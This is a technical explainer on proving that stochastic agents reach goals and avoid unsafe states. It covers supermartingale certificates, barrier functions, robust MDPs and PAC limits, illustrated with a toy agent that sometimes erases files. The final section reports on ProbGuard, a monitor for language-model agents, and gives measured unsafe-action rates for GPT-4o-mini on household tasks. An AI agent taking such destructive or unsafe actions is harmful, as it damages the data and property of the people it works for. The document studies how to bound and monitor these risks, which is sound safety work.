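Suppose someone restores the erased file whenever the file agent reaches F, and the agent returns to W after every D or F. The duty is to finish jobs infinitely often, so B contains D, and A contains W and F. Under always-careful, we can set r(D) = 0, r(W) = 10.01 and r(F) = 11.01. From W, the expected next value is 0.899 × 10.01 + 0.001 × 11.01 ≈ 9.01, a drop of 1. From F, the value also drops by 1. From D, it rises by 10.01, which is allowed with M = 10.01. The agent therefore almost surely keeps finishing jobs forever, taking about 10 steps per job on average.

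The fixed limit M can make this method fail on very simple programs. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2026) gives an example with no randomness. In each round, the program counts down from n to 0 and then increases n by 1. Every countdown ends, so the program starts infinitely many rounds. But no Streett supermartingale exists, because r must fall during ever longer countdowns, while each new round may raise it by at most M.

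Their generalised Streett supermartingale removes the condition at states in B, so the time left in the countdown is a certificate. They prove that such a certificate exists exactly when, from every state, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite.

This still excludes systems where that number is finite with probability 1 but has an infinite average. In another of their examples, an agent at 0 jumps to 2 with probability 1/2, to 4 with probability 1/4, to 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and then walks down one step at a time. It always reaches 1. But each possible jump adds at least 1/2 to the expected number of steps spent at 2 or above, so the average is infinite.

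A certificate made of two numbers solves this. The first is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, and shows that the agent cannot keep visiting 0 without also visiting 1. The second is the position itself, and shows that the agent cannot stay at 2 or above forever. Kura and Unno call such certificates lexicographic, and their prototype tool can find some automatically.

Even lexicographic certificates do not cover every case. A third type assigns each state a probability distribution over the number of remaining visits to A. Such a certificate exists whenever the system almost surely satisfies the Streett pair, but Kura and Unno know of no algorithm that searches for them.

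### Complete certificates with ordinary numbers

For Markov chains with countably many states, Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) obtain completeness without using distributions. They start from Orey's theorem, which states that a chain almost surely satisfies a Streett pair (A, B) if, from every state in A, it later visits B with at least some fixed positive probability.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a chain that passes through A once and then stays forever in a state outside both sets satisfies the pair, although it can't reach B from A. Abate and colleagues therefore add absorbing regions, which the chain never leaves once it enters them. They prove that suitable regions exist whenever the chain almost surely satisfies the property. A proof then has to show that the regions are absorbing and that the chain almost surely reaches them. The second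 part is ordinary almost-sure termination, so any complete rule for termination, including the one from 2024, yields a complete rule for omega-regular properties.

Their main example is a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with $1 and wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin. Once in debt, the gambler can keep borrowing, but wins with a probability below 1/2. If that probability is 0.45, a gambler who is $1 in debt gets out of it with probability 0.45/0.55 ≈ 82%. Each fall into debt is therefore permanent with probability 18%, so the gambler almost surely ends up in debt forever. The new certificates can prove this, but a generalised Streett supermartingale cannot, because the expected number of tosses before the first debt is infinite.

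### Allowing negative values

Completeness is of little use if a tool can search only for simple functions, such as linear ones or polynomials. Requiring a certificate to be nonnegative rules out some of these functions. Suppose a program subtracts 1 from x, then 2, then 3 and so on, until x is negative. The function x decreases at every step, but it is negative at the end, so it doesn't meet the requirement. The function max(x + 1, 0) does, but it isn't linear.

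In *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026) study when a certificate may become negative. They use a known counterexample to show that dropping the non-negativity requirement altogether is unsound. A program starts with x = 0 and stops when x is negative. It sets x to −4 with probability 1/4 in round one, to −8 with probability 1/8 in round two, and so on. The expected value of x falls by 1 in every round, because the negative value doubles in size as its probability halves, yet the program stops with probability only about 42%.

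The counterexample relies on a probability that changes from round to round, but search tools often allow only constant branching probabilities. For a class of programs without such changing probabilities, Takisaka and colleagues prove that polynomial certificates that may become negative are sound if each random sample comes from a bounded range. An earlier result of this type covered only termination and linear certificates.

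In tests on 170 synthetic programs, the method verified between 20.0 and 23.5 percentage points more of them than a version that required non-negative values. The gain is large, but programs written for a benchmark may not resemble those that people want to verify.

### Searching for a certificate

A typical search has four steps:

1. Specify the goal or duty, the choices that the policy leaves open, and an invariant that holds at every reachable state.
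2. Choose a template, such as V = ax + b, with unknown coefficients.
3. Turn the rule's conditions into inequalities and solve them for the coefficients.
4. Check the resulting function at every state that satisfies the invariant.

For the walk that moves down with probability 2/3, the template V = ax + b has an expected next value of ax + b − a/3. A drop of at least 1 therefore requires a ≥ 3, and V is never negative if b ≥ 0. The smallest solution is V = 3x, as before.

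The invariant matters because some certificates are valid only for reachable states. McIver and colleagues give the example of a program that subtracts 1 from x with probability 1/2 in each round and stops when x is exactly 0. It almost surely stops if x starts as a nonnegative integer, but it never stops if x starts at 0.5.

The final check must cover every relevant state. For a symmetric walk on a two-dimensional grid, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana propose V = √(ln(1 + distance from the origin)), which is known to be a supermartingale far from the origin. At the point (1, 1), however, V is 0.939, while its average over the four neighbouring points is 0.958. Its expected value therefore rises there, and the certificate is invalid as stated. The walk does reach the origin almost surely, so some valid V exists by the completeness theorem.

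If the solver finds no solution, the template may be too simple. Kura and colleagues report that their tool, which searches for lower bounds, cannot find many exact bounds because those bounds need exponential functions. The rule may also be too weak. On the symmetric walk, the template V = ax + b has no solution when V must drop by 1 in expectation, because its expected value stays the same for every a. The same template works with the 2018 rule.

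Takisaka and colleagues point out that a lexicographic certificate is a sequence of simpler ones, each covering part of the set A. If a tool can find a certificate for only some of the states, it can therefore add those states to B and then search for a certificate for the rest.

A failed search therefore does not normally show that the agent misses its goal. One exception is a finite system where the template for a ranking supermartingale has a separate unknown for every reachable state. The template then includes every possible function, so if the inequalities have no solution, some policy reaches the goal with probability less than 1. For always-wait, the only inequality is V(W) ≤ V(W) − 1, which has no solution, and the agent never finishes.

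## Proving that an unsafe state is unlikely ever to be reached

A ranking supermartingale can show that always-careful almost surely reaches D or F, but not how likely it is to reach F. Other supermartingales give an upper bound on that probability, even for infinite systems.

### Ville's inequality

Suppose V is a nonnegative supermartingale and a run starts in state s. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, states that for any number λ > 0,

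probability that V ever reaches λ or more ≤ V(s)/λ.

To prove this bound, we stop each run as soon as V reaches λ. The expected value of V after n steps is still at most V(s). V is at least λ on every stopped run and never negative on the others, so λ times the probability of having stopped by step n is at most V(s). This holds for every n, so the probability that V ever reaches λ is at most V(s)/λ.

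With λ = 1, the inequality gives a certificate for safety. The function V must meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every state where V is below 1, the expected next value of V is at most its current value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s is then at most V(s).

For always-careful, let V(W) = 1/101 ≈ 0.0099, V(F) = 1 and V(D) = 0. The expected next value from W is 0.001 + 0.899/101 = 1/101, so the conditions hold. Rounding V(W) up to 0.00991 also works, but rounding it down to 0.0099 makes the certificate fail because the expected next value, 0.0099001, then exceeds V(W).

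If we don't know which actions the agent will take, we can use the highest risk under any policy, V(W) = 1/26 ≈ 0.0385, which meets the conditions for all three actions. We can still prove that the agent is safe if it is allowed to wait, but we can't prove that it finishes.

The true probability of reaching an unsafe state satisfies the three conditions, so an exact certificate always exists. The hard part is finding a formula for it, or for a slightly larger function that also satisfies them.

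### A walk with and without a floor

Consider a walk on the whole numbers that moves up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6, and suppose that 10 is unsafe. Let V(x) = 1.5^(x−10). A step up multiplies V by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5, so the expected next value is

(0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6/1.5) × V = (0.6 + 0.4) × V = V.

Since V is 1 at 10, the probability of ever reaching 10 from 0 is at most 1.5⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%, and here the bound is exact. The bound can cover unlimited time because the walk tends to drift away from 10, and the probability of reaching 10 falls as it does.

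The certificate fails if the walk has a floor, so that a step down from 0 leaves it at 0. The certificate's expected next value from 0 is then 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 = 1.2 times its current value. No other function can replace it, because there are now only ten safe states, each with a path to 10, so the walk reaches 10 with probability 1, after about 800 steps on average. Such floors are common in practice. For example, a router's queue cannot hold fewer than zero packets.

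### A certificate for a limited time

If the agent runs for only T steps, we can let the expected value of V rise by up to a fixed amount c at each step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most V(s) + cT. This bound follows from Ville's inequality, because V plus c times the number of remaining steps is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at V(s) + cT.

For the walk with a floor, 1.5^(x−10) rises on average only at 0, by about 0.0035 per step, which gives a bound of 36% over 100 steps. The function V(x) = 1 − t(x)/800, where t(x) is the average number of steps from x to 10, gives a tighter bound. It starts very close to 0 and rises on average by 1/800 per step, so the bound over 100 steps is 12.5%.

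This weaker certificate is the one to use when an agent keeps running a constant risk, because no useful bound then holds over unlimited time. For the file agent that starts a new job after each D, let V be 1 at F and 0 elsewhere. Then c = 0.001 under always-careful, and the bound is 0.001T, the same as the union bound on the per-step risks.

The weaker certificate can also give a tighter bound over short periods. For the original always-careful policy, the same V bounds the risk over five steps at 0.5%, close to the true 0.41%. From ten steps onwards, the 0.99% bound for unlimited time is tighter.

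### Barrier functions and stochastic invariants

In control theory, these certificates are called stochastic barrier functions. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) traces them to work by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas from 2004 and 2007. V is usually scaled to be at most 1 at the initial states and at least λ at the unsafe ones, which limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to 1/λ. In a system without randomness, V never rises, so no run can reach an unsafe state. V can rise during a run of a stochastic system, but a large λ makes the run unlikely to reach an unsafe state.

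A stochastic invariant is a set of states together with a limit on the probability that a run ever leaves it. For always-careful, the set containing W and D is a stochastic invariant with a limit of 1/101.

Stochastic invariants let us combine a safety proof with a liveness proof. The ranking supermartingale from the previous section shows that always-careful almost surely either reaches D or leaves the set by entering F. It leaves the set with probability at most 1/101, so it reaches D with probability at least 100/101 ≈ 99.01%.

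### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, combine the two proofs in a single function, the reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that the agent reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p, a continuous function V must meet four conditions:

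- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step.

Ville's inequality implies that V ever reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. Because V keeps falling in expectation and cannot become negative, almost surely either the run reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). The run therefore reaches the target first with probability at least p.

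For always-careful with target D and p = 0.98, the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 50. We can set V(W) = 1, V(D) = 0 and V(F) = 51. The expected next value from W is 0.051 + 0.899 = 0.95, which is 0.05 less than V(W), so the certificate is valid. The same method works for any p below 100/101, but at 100/101 the expected value no longer falls. If the target is empty and ε is 0, the conditions reduce to those of a stochastic barrier function.

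The same certificate can give a tighter bound on the risk than the 2022 theorem states. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) considers systems where V can rise only a limited amount in one step, so a run needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state. If the expected value of V after each step is also at most γ times its current value, with γ below 1, the risk is at most γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ. This follows from applying Ville's inequality to V/γᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far. In the paper's example, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 100, the bound falls from 1% to less than 0.14%.

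### General temporal requirements

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to every omega-regular requirement. The method combines the system with an automaton that accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. The rejecting states are those from which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state.

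Their certificate has three parts. The first is an invariant, which contains every reachable state. The second is a safety function S, which must meet these conditions on the invariant:

- S is at most some number η ≤ 0 at the start, and at least 0 at rejecting states.
- While S is at most 0 and the automaton is not in a rejecting state, the expected value of S falls by at least ε at each step.
- The possible changes of S in one step all lie in a fixed interval of length M.

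The third part is a nonnegative liveness function L. While S is at most 0, L must fall in expectation by at least a fixed amount at states that are neither accepting nor rejecting, and may rise by at most a fixed amount at accepting states. If the automaton has a choice of transitions, S and L must meet their conditions under the same choice.

The states where S is negative form a stochastic invariant. A run leaves it with probability at most exp(8ηε/M²), and a run that stays inside visits accepting states infinitely often with probability 1. The requirement therefore holds with probability at least 1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

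With this rule, S can be a simple function. For the walk without a floor, take S(x) = x − 10. S starts at η = −10, falls by ε = 0.2 per step on average, and changes by between −1 and 1 at each step, so M = 2. The bound on the probability of reaching 10 is exp(−4) ≈ 1.8%, close to the exact 1.7%. The formula works because exp(0.4(x − 10)) is a nonnegative supermartingale. Searching for a linear function therefore gives an exponential bound.

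The rule also provides no certificate with a positive probability bound for a system with finitely many states, because S has to keep falling for as long as it is negative. For example, the file agent cannot keep lowering S once it has settled in D. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are incomplete. The simple certificate from Ville's inequality is a better choice for finite-state systems.

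In each of eleven verification and control tasks, all involving walks with one state variable, a prototype proved that the requirement would be met with probability at least 0.9999. Each proof took between 0.35 seconds and about three minutes. In the verification tasks, the walk starts between 2 and 3, adds a random number between −2 and 1 at each step, and gets stuck if it passes 100. The function exp(1.5(x − 100)) satisfies the three conditions for a safety certificate, so the chance of ever passing 100 is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The tests therefore show that the method can handle several forms of requirement, but they don't show that it gives tight bounds when failure is a realistic possibility.

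### Training a neural network as the certificate

A robot's state usually consists of real numbers such as positions and speeds, and its policy may be a neural network. Polynomial certificates are hard to find for such systems. Žikelić and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to be the reach-avoid supermartingale. Their 2022 method has four steps:

1. Train an initial policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for being in the target and a penalty for being in an unsafe state.
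2. Train the certificate and the policy together on a grid of states, penalising every violation of the certificate's conditions.
3. Check the conditions over the whole state space. If they all hold, the proof is complete.
4. Otherwise, add the states where the check failed to the training set, use a finer grid, and return to step 2.

Step 3 has to cover infinitely many states, although the grid is finite. The check relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be the constants for the system, the policy and the certificate. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the expected fall of V at a state and at a nearby grid point can differ by at most τK, where

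K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1).

So if the expected value of V falls by more than τK at every relevant grid point, it falls everywhere the condition requires. To bound the expected next value, the verifier divides the possible noise into intervals and uses an upper bound on V for each one. The conditions on initial and unsafe states are easier to check, since the verifier only needs to bound V on each grid cell.

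*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) explains that training can use samples, but the final check needs full knowledge of the model.

Žikelić and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that first trains a ranking supermartingale for the goal and then derives a safety bound from it. The table shows the highest probabilities each method could prove.

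| Task | Goal and safety together | Goal first, safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two state variables | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum with noise | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | no proof |

These are lower limits, so the policies may be safer than the figures suggest.

The researchers also tried to repair policies that had received only a fifth as much initial training. When they kept the policy fixed and trained only the certificate, they could not prove a bound on any task. Training both gave bounds of 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but still no bound on the pendulum.

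Bounds are harder to prove for longer tasks. In the 2023 paper, an agent must cross a square area divided into nine rooms without touching the walls. The 2022 method could not prove any bound for the whole task, so the researchers split it into moves between rooms and trained a separate policy and certificate for each. The bounds for individual moves included 57.7% and 75.1%. A route's bound is the product of its moves' bounds, so three moves at 75% each would guarantee only a 42% probability of success.

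### Using a value function as the certificate

Reinforcement learning often already computes a value function, which gives the expected discounted reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that this function can serve as a certificate if the reward is chosen suitably. When the requirement is to visit a target infinitely often, the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the target. The certificate is then 1/(1 − γ) − U, where γ is the discount factor and U is the value function. This works if the policy almost surely keeps returning to the target and the expected time to reach it is uniformly bounded. A second reward design covers general Streett pairs.

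We can try this on always-careful with the target "D or F" and γ = 0.99. The value function is 100 in D and F and 90.91 in W, so the certificate is 0 in D and F and 9.09 in W. From W, the certificate falls by 0.918 per step in expectation. Dividing 9.09 by 0.918 gives 9.90, the correct average number of steps from W to the target.

This could replace a difficult search with ordinary training followed by a check. If the check succeeds, the proof is valid no matter how inaccurate the training was. But someone still has to supply an invariant, and the theorems cover only requirements that hold with probability 1. The tests used exact calculations on a 20 × 20 grid. For each of eight requirements, the check accepted the certificate for a policy that satisfied the requirement almost surely and rejected the certificate for a policy that did not. Whether the method works with neural networks and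 continuous states is still open.

The natural counterpart for bounding the risk of F is the expected discounted cost of reaching F, which is 0.0090 in W under always-careful. Its expected value rises to 0.0091 after one step, so it fails as a certificate for unlimited time. It still works for a limited time. With c ≈ 0.00009, it bounds the risk over 100 steps at 1.8%.

### How these proofs go wrong

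The most basic mistake is to check the conditions only on samples. Suppose we estimate the expected next value of V in W from 100 careful steps. With probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%, none of them leads to F. A certificate with V(W) = 0 then passes the test, even though V(W) = 0 would mean that the agent never erases a file. Žikelić and colleagues mention a method that learns a barrier function without a model of the environment. The method gives no guarantee because it never verifies the function.

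A valid certificate can also give a bound too loose to use. The formula exp(8ηε/M²) depends on the size of the largest possible jump but not on how rare that jump is. We can apply it to always-careful by adding a step counter to the state, so that S can keep falling in D. If S has a fixed value in W, the best bound on the risk of F is 82%, while the true risk is 0.99%.

Grid-based checks become impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 100 grid points along each axis, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion. Smaller Lipschitz constants allow a coarser grid, so the 2022 training method penalises large ones.

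The model may also simplify time by treating it as a series of discrete steps. Neustroev and colleagues point out that a certificate for such a model guarantees nothing about a system that changes continuously. For example, a quantity that loses half its value in a step lasting one unit of time falls to 50%, but one that decays continuously at a rate of 0.5 falls only to 61% in the same time. Their certificates use a continuous-time version of the expected change and can also bound the probability that the system stays in its target after reaching it.

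Finally, the model's probabilities have to be right. For the walk without a floor, the certificate 1.5^(x−10) proves a risk of 1.7% if the walk moves up with probability 0.4. If that probability is really 0.45, the walk reaches 10 with probability 13%, and if it is 0.5, the walk reaches 10 with probability 1.

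## Giving guarantees when transition probabilities are learned

We usually estimate transition probabilities from data, so they have a margin of error. Suppose we know only that a careful step erases a file with probability between 0.0005 and 0.002, and finishes the job with probability exactly 0.10. If the true probability of erasing a file is r, always-careful reaches F with probability r/(0.10 + r), which lies between 0.50% and 1.96%. At the estimate r = 0.001 the risk is 0.99%, so a check that uses only the estimate would accept a 1% bound, even though the true risk may be almost twice that. A 2% bound holds for every value in the range.

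### Planning against the worst case

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. It is a type of robust MDP, which has a set of allowed transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust MDP as a game between the agent, which picks actions, and an opponent called nature, which picks probabilities from the allowed set.

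Worst-case value iteration works like ordinary value iteration, except that every round uses the most harmful allowed distribution for each action. When the transition probabilities are given as intervals, this distribution is easy to compute. The algorithm gives every transition its lowest allowed probability, then distributes the remainder, starting with the worst next state.

For always-careful, the worst next state is F, then W, then D. Suppose the chance of D is also uncertain, between 0.08 and 0.12. The worst case is then 0.002 for F, 0.08 for D and 0.918 for staying in W, so the risk of eventually reaching F is 0.002/0.082 ≈ 2.44%. The 2% bound no longer holds, although we know as much about deletions as before, because a slower agent takes a larger number of careful steps and each one could erase a file.

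This calculation takes the worst case separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. The resulting guarantee can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a job has two stages that succeed with probabilities θ and 1 − θ, where θ is the same unknown number between 0.1 and 0.9. The job then succeeds with probability at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. If the two probabilities can vary separately, both can be 0.1, and the guarantee falls to 1%. However, finding a robust policy without rectangularity is NP-hard in general, as Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) note in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*.

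The bound can also depend on whether the transition probabilities may change during a run. Under static uncertainty they are fixed once, while under dynamic uncertainty they may change on every visit to a state. The always-careful policy has the same bound in both cases because 0.002 is the worst risk at every step, so the 1.96% bound still holds if the risk drifts within its range during a run.

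Suilen and colleagues add that nature may or may not see the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities. Suppose one action succeeds with probability x and another with probability 1 − x, where nature chooses x between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action first, the agent can guarantee only a 10% chance of success. If it doesn't, the agent can pick an action by tossing a fair coin and succeed half the time, whatever x is.

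Giving nature more freedom than the real environment has makes a guarantee weaker but never false, whereas giving it less can make the guarantee false.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose we record 10,000 careful steps, of which 1,000 end in D and 10 in F, so the estimated risk per step is 0.001. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality to build an interval around such an estimate. For N samples and a permitted error rate γ, the interval extends √(ln(2/γ)/(2N)) on either side. With γ = 5%, this is 0.0136, so the risk could be as high as 0.0146, almost 15 times the estimate.

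Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of the same width for rare and common events, so it is a poor choice for rare failures. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Schnitzer and colleagues mention, uses the exact binomial distribution. For the same data, it runs from 0.00048 to 0.00184.

A guarantee for the whole model needs every interval to be right at once. By the union bound, we can ensure this by dividing the permitted error among the transitions. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives each of n unknown transitions an error rate of γ/n. (The formula printed in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* divides the interval's width instead of its error rate. This would make the intervals narrower as the model grows, so it seems to be a slip.)

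Always-careful has two unknown probabilities, those of D and F, which together determine the chance of staying. With an error rate of 2.5% for each interval, the chance of D lies between 0.093 and 0.107, and the chance of F between 0.00043 and 0.00197. The worst combination gives a risk of 2.07% per run, so ten thousand steps with an estimated risk of 0.99% are not quite enough to establish a 2% bound this way.

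The same data contain 1,010 complete runs, 10 of which ended in a deletion. Applying Clopper–Pearson directly to the runs gives an upper limit of 1.8%. This limit is tighter because it needs only one interval, but it applies only to the always-careful policy. A learned model can also give bounds for policies that nobody has run.

Dividing the error among 1,000 unknown transitions makes Hoeffding intervals only 1.7 times as wide as they would be for one transition with the same number of samples per transition. The bigger difficulty is that each transition needs its own samples. In the version of the file agent with backups, each action has the same probabilities in B as in W, so we can pool the counts from both states.

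Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to transitions that are related but not identical. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable channels. At each position, the chance of successful communication is a known weighted sum of the channels' unknown reliabilities. The interval for one position therefore rules out some pairs of reliabilities, which can narrow the interval even at positions the rover has never visited.

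### What zero failures can support

Suppose n independent runs all finish without a deletion. If the risk per run were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out every p for which that probability is below 5% at 95% confidence. The largest remaining p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

Supporting a 1% bound therefore takes 299 runs without a deletion, or 473 runs with one deletion. An agent has to be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of completing 299 runs without a deletion. Always-careful meets the 1% bound but would do so only about 5% of the time, while an agent with a risk of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

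The 95% means that an agent that violates the bound passes the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the bound. The calculation fails if the tester keeps going until 299 clean runs occur in a row, or if the runs are copies of one another. For example, a deterministic agent given the same request in the same folder repeats the same run, so the repeats count as only one independent run.

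The guarantee also depends on whether we count steps or runs. After 299 careful steps without a failure, we can bound the risk of a step at 1%, but the risk of a whole run could still be 0.01/0.11 ≈ 9%.

### Why probability-1 claims are fragile

Always-careful has a 99.01% chance of never erasing a file because D is final. Suppose instead that on each step in D, a background program has a one-in-a-billion chance of overwriting a file. The agent then almost surely reaches F, so its chance of never erasing a file falls from 99.01% to 0. A test that observed 10,000 steps in D would miss this transition 99.999% of the time.

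Intervals do not solve the problem, because any upper limit above 0 on the risk per step makes the worst-case probability of eventually reaching F equal to 1. After 10,000 steps in D without reaching F, the 95% upper limit is still about 0.0003. The worst case over the next 100 steps in D is only 3%, and more data would lower it further. Although bounds over a limited time change gradually with the transition probabilities, bounds over unlimited time can jump when a probability of 0 becomes positive.

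One remedy is to know the transition graph. If the program exits in D and loses its access to the folder, the designer may be able to rule out any transition to F. Probability-1 claims about a finite system then need no samples, because they depend only on the graph. Schnitzer and colleagues say that methods for general temporal formulas often assume a known graph and replace any lower limit of 0 on a known transition's probability with a small positive number.

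It can also be enough to know a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. If p_min is 0.001, then 2,995 steps in D without a transition to F rule out such a transition at 95% confidence. But sampling can't confirm p_min, since it would miss a one-in-a-billion transition. For a protocol whose only randomness is fair coin tosses, p_min can be calculated from the design. It is hard to see how to find p_min for a language model, which can give an action an extremely small probability.

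### Certifying that a goal is reached

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies whether samples can certify that a given policy reaches a goal with probability 1. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, which must decrease in expectation at every step before the goal.

They show that, if nothing else is known, the number of samples needed to check a proposed certificate has no limit that depends only on the size of the MDP and the desired confidence. In their example, an agent moves from a start state to a waiting state, and from there to the goal with probability ε per step. Until the agent reaches the goal, the data look the same as if ε were 0, in which case no certificate exists. Observing the move to the goal with 95% probability takes about 3/ε samples, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

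Akshay and colleagues claim the same for finding a certificate, but this example does not prove it. Their definition allows any expected decrease greater than 0, so the values 2, 1 and 0 form a valid certificate for every positive ε, and a learner could output them without taking any samples.

A different example repairs the proof. Suppose an agent in state a or state b almost always stays where it is. In one possible model, a leads to b and b leads to the goal; in the other, b leads to a and a leads to the goal. The certificate must be higher at whichever state is farther from the goal, and a learner that has not yet seen the agent move can only guess which state that is.

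Knowing p_min makes learning possible. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and computes the expected time to the goal in the estimated model, where it falls by exactly 1 per step on average. If the longest expected time is B and the estimated probabilities are off by at most η in total, the computed time falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average in the real system. It is therefore a valid certificate if η is below 1/B.

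For always-careful with the goal "D or F", B is 9.90, so a total error below 0.101 is enough. The guarantee given in advance uses only p_min and the number of steps to the goal. With p_min = 0.001, it requires an error below 0.0005, which takes roughly 40,000 times as many samples. The number of samples the theorem requires also grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal, and Akshay and colleagues leave open whether this growth is necessary.

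In their tests on seven models, the condition η < 1/B failed for three, but the certificate was valid for all seven, so the condition is conservative. The tests don't show how well the method learns from samples, because each "true" model was produced by perturbing the learned one.

### Which temporal goals can an agent learn?

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) applies the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning standard to an agent that has to find a good policy by itself. The user picks a margin ε and an error rate δ. In every environment, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the LTL formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

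They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any trace are enough to determine whether the trace satisfies it. These are the formulas that are both safety and co-safety properties. "No deletion within 1,000 steps" is learnable, but "never F" and "eventually D" are not.

The proof uses two environments with two actions. In one environment, action a leads to the goal with probability p and action b leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The other environment swaps the two actions. Always taking the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, but the learner can't tell the environments apart until something happens. Until then, any guess is wrong at least half the time in one of them, so the learner needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) samples to keep its probability of error at or below δ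 in both. For δ = 5%, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

The same construction works for every formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. Every such formula has a repeating trace where, after any number of repetitions, a different continuation could reverse the verdict. For "never F", this trace is W W W…, which satisfies the formula, but an F after any number of Ws would violate it. Yang and colleagues label the states so that the agent keeps producing the repeating trace until it moves to the good or the bad region.

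This theorem is consistent with the interval guarantees above. An interval model gives a valid bound on a policy's performance at the stated confidence, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. PAC learning provides the stronger guarantee that the policy is close to the best one.

Extra knowledge helps here too. Fu and Topcu (2014) gave a PAC method for when the transition graph is known, and Brázdil and others (2014) gave one for reaching a goal when the minimum transition probability is known. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) requires neither, but it does require knowing how long a run takes to settle into its final pattern. This is measured by the ε-recurrence time, the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state in some set twice and will never leave that set.

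Their algorithm assumes that any action it has tried too few times leads to success. The best policy in this optimistic model therefore explores such actions. The algorithm returns that policy once it has tried enough times each action the policy is likely to use. The number of samples is polynomial in the recurrence time and the other parameters.

For the file agent with ε = 1%, the recurrence time is about 45 steps. If we know only that p_min is 0.001 and that there are three states, the paper's general formula gives a limit of about 32 billion steps. Knowing p_min is therefore enough to derive a guarantee, but it may be useless in practice.

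Another option is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive result to objectives whose scores can be determined to within any chosen margin after a computable number of steps, such as discounted sums. It also describes several methods that turn an LTL formula into rewards with an adjustable parameter. The best policy for these rewards becomes optimal for the formula only as the parameter approaches a limit, so learning a policy that does well on the rewards at a fixed setting does not guarantee a good policy for the formula.

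### ProbGuard and language-model agents

A language-model agent has too many states to count transitions between them. *ProbGuard* therefore describes each state by a few yes-or-no predicates. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is one state of a Markov chain, and *ProbGuard* estimates the transition probabilities from recorded runs.

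If the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold while the agent works, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning gives the safety rule, the current state and the predicted risk, and the agent then decides what to do.

The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task to learn the chain.

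| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| halt the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| halt the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warnings were better than halting at a threshold of 0.5 on both measures.

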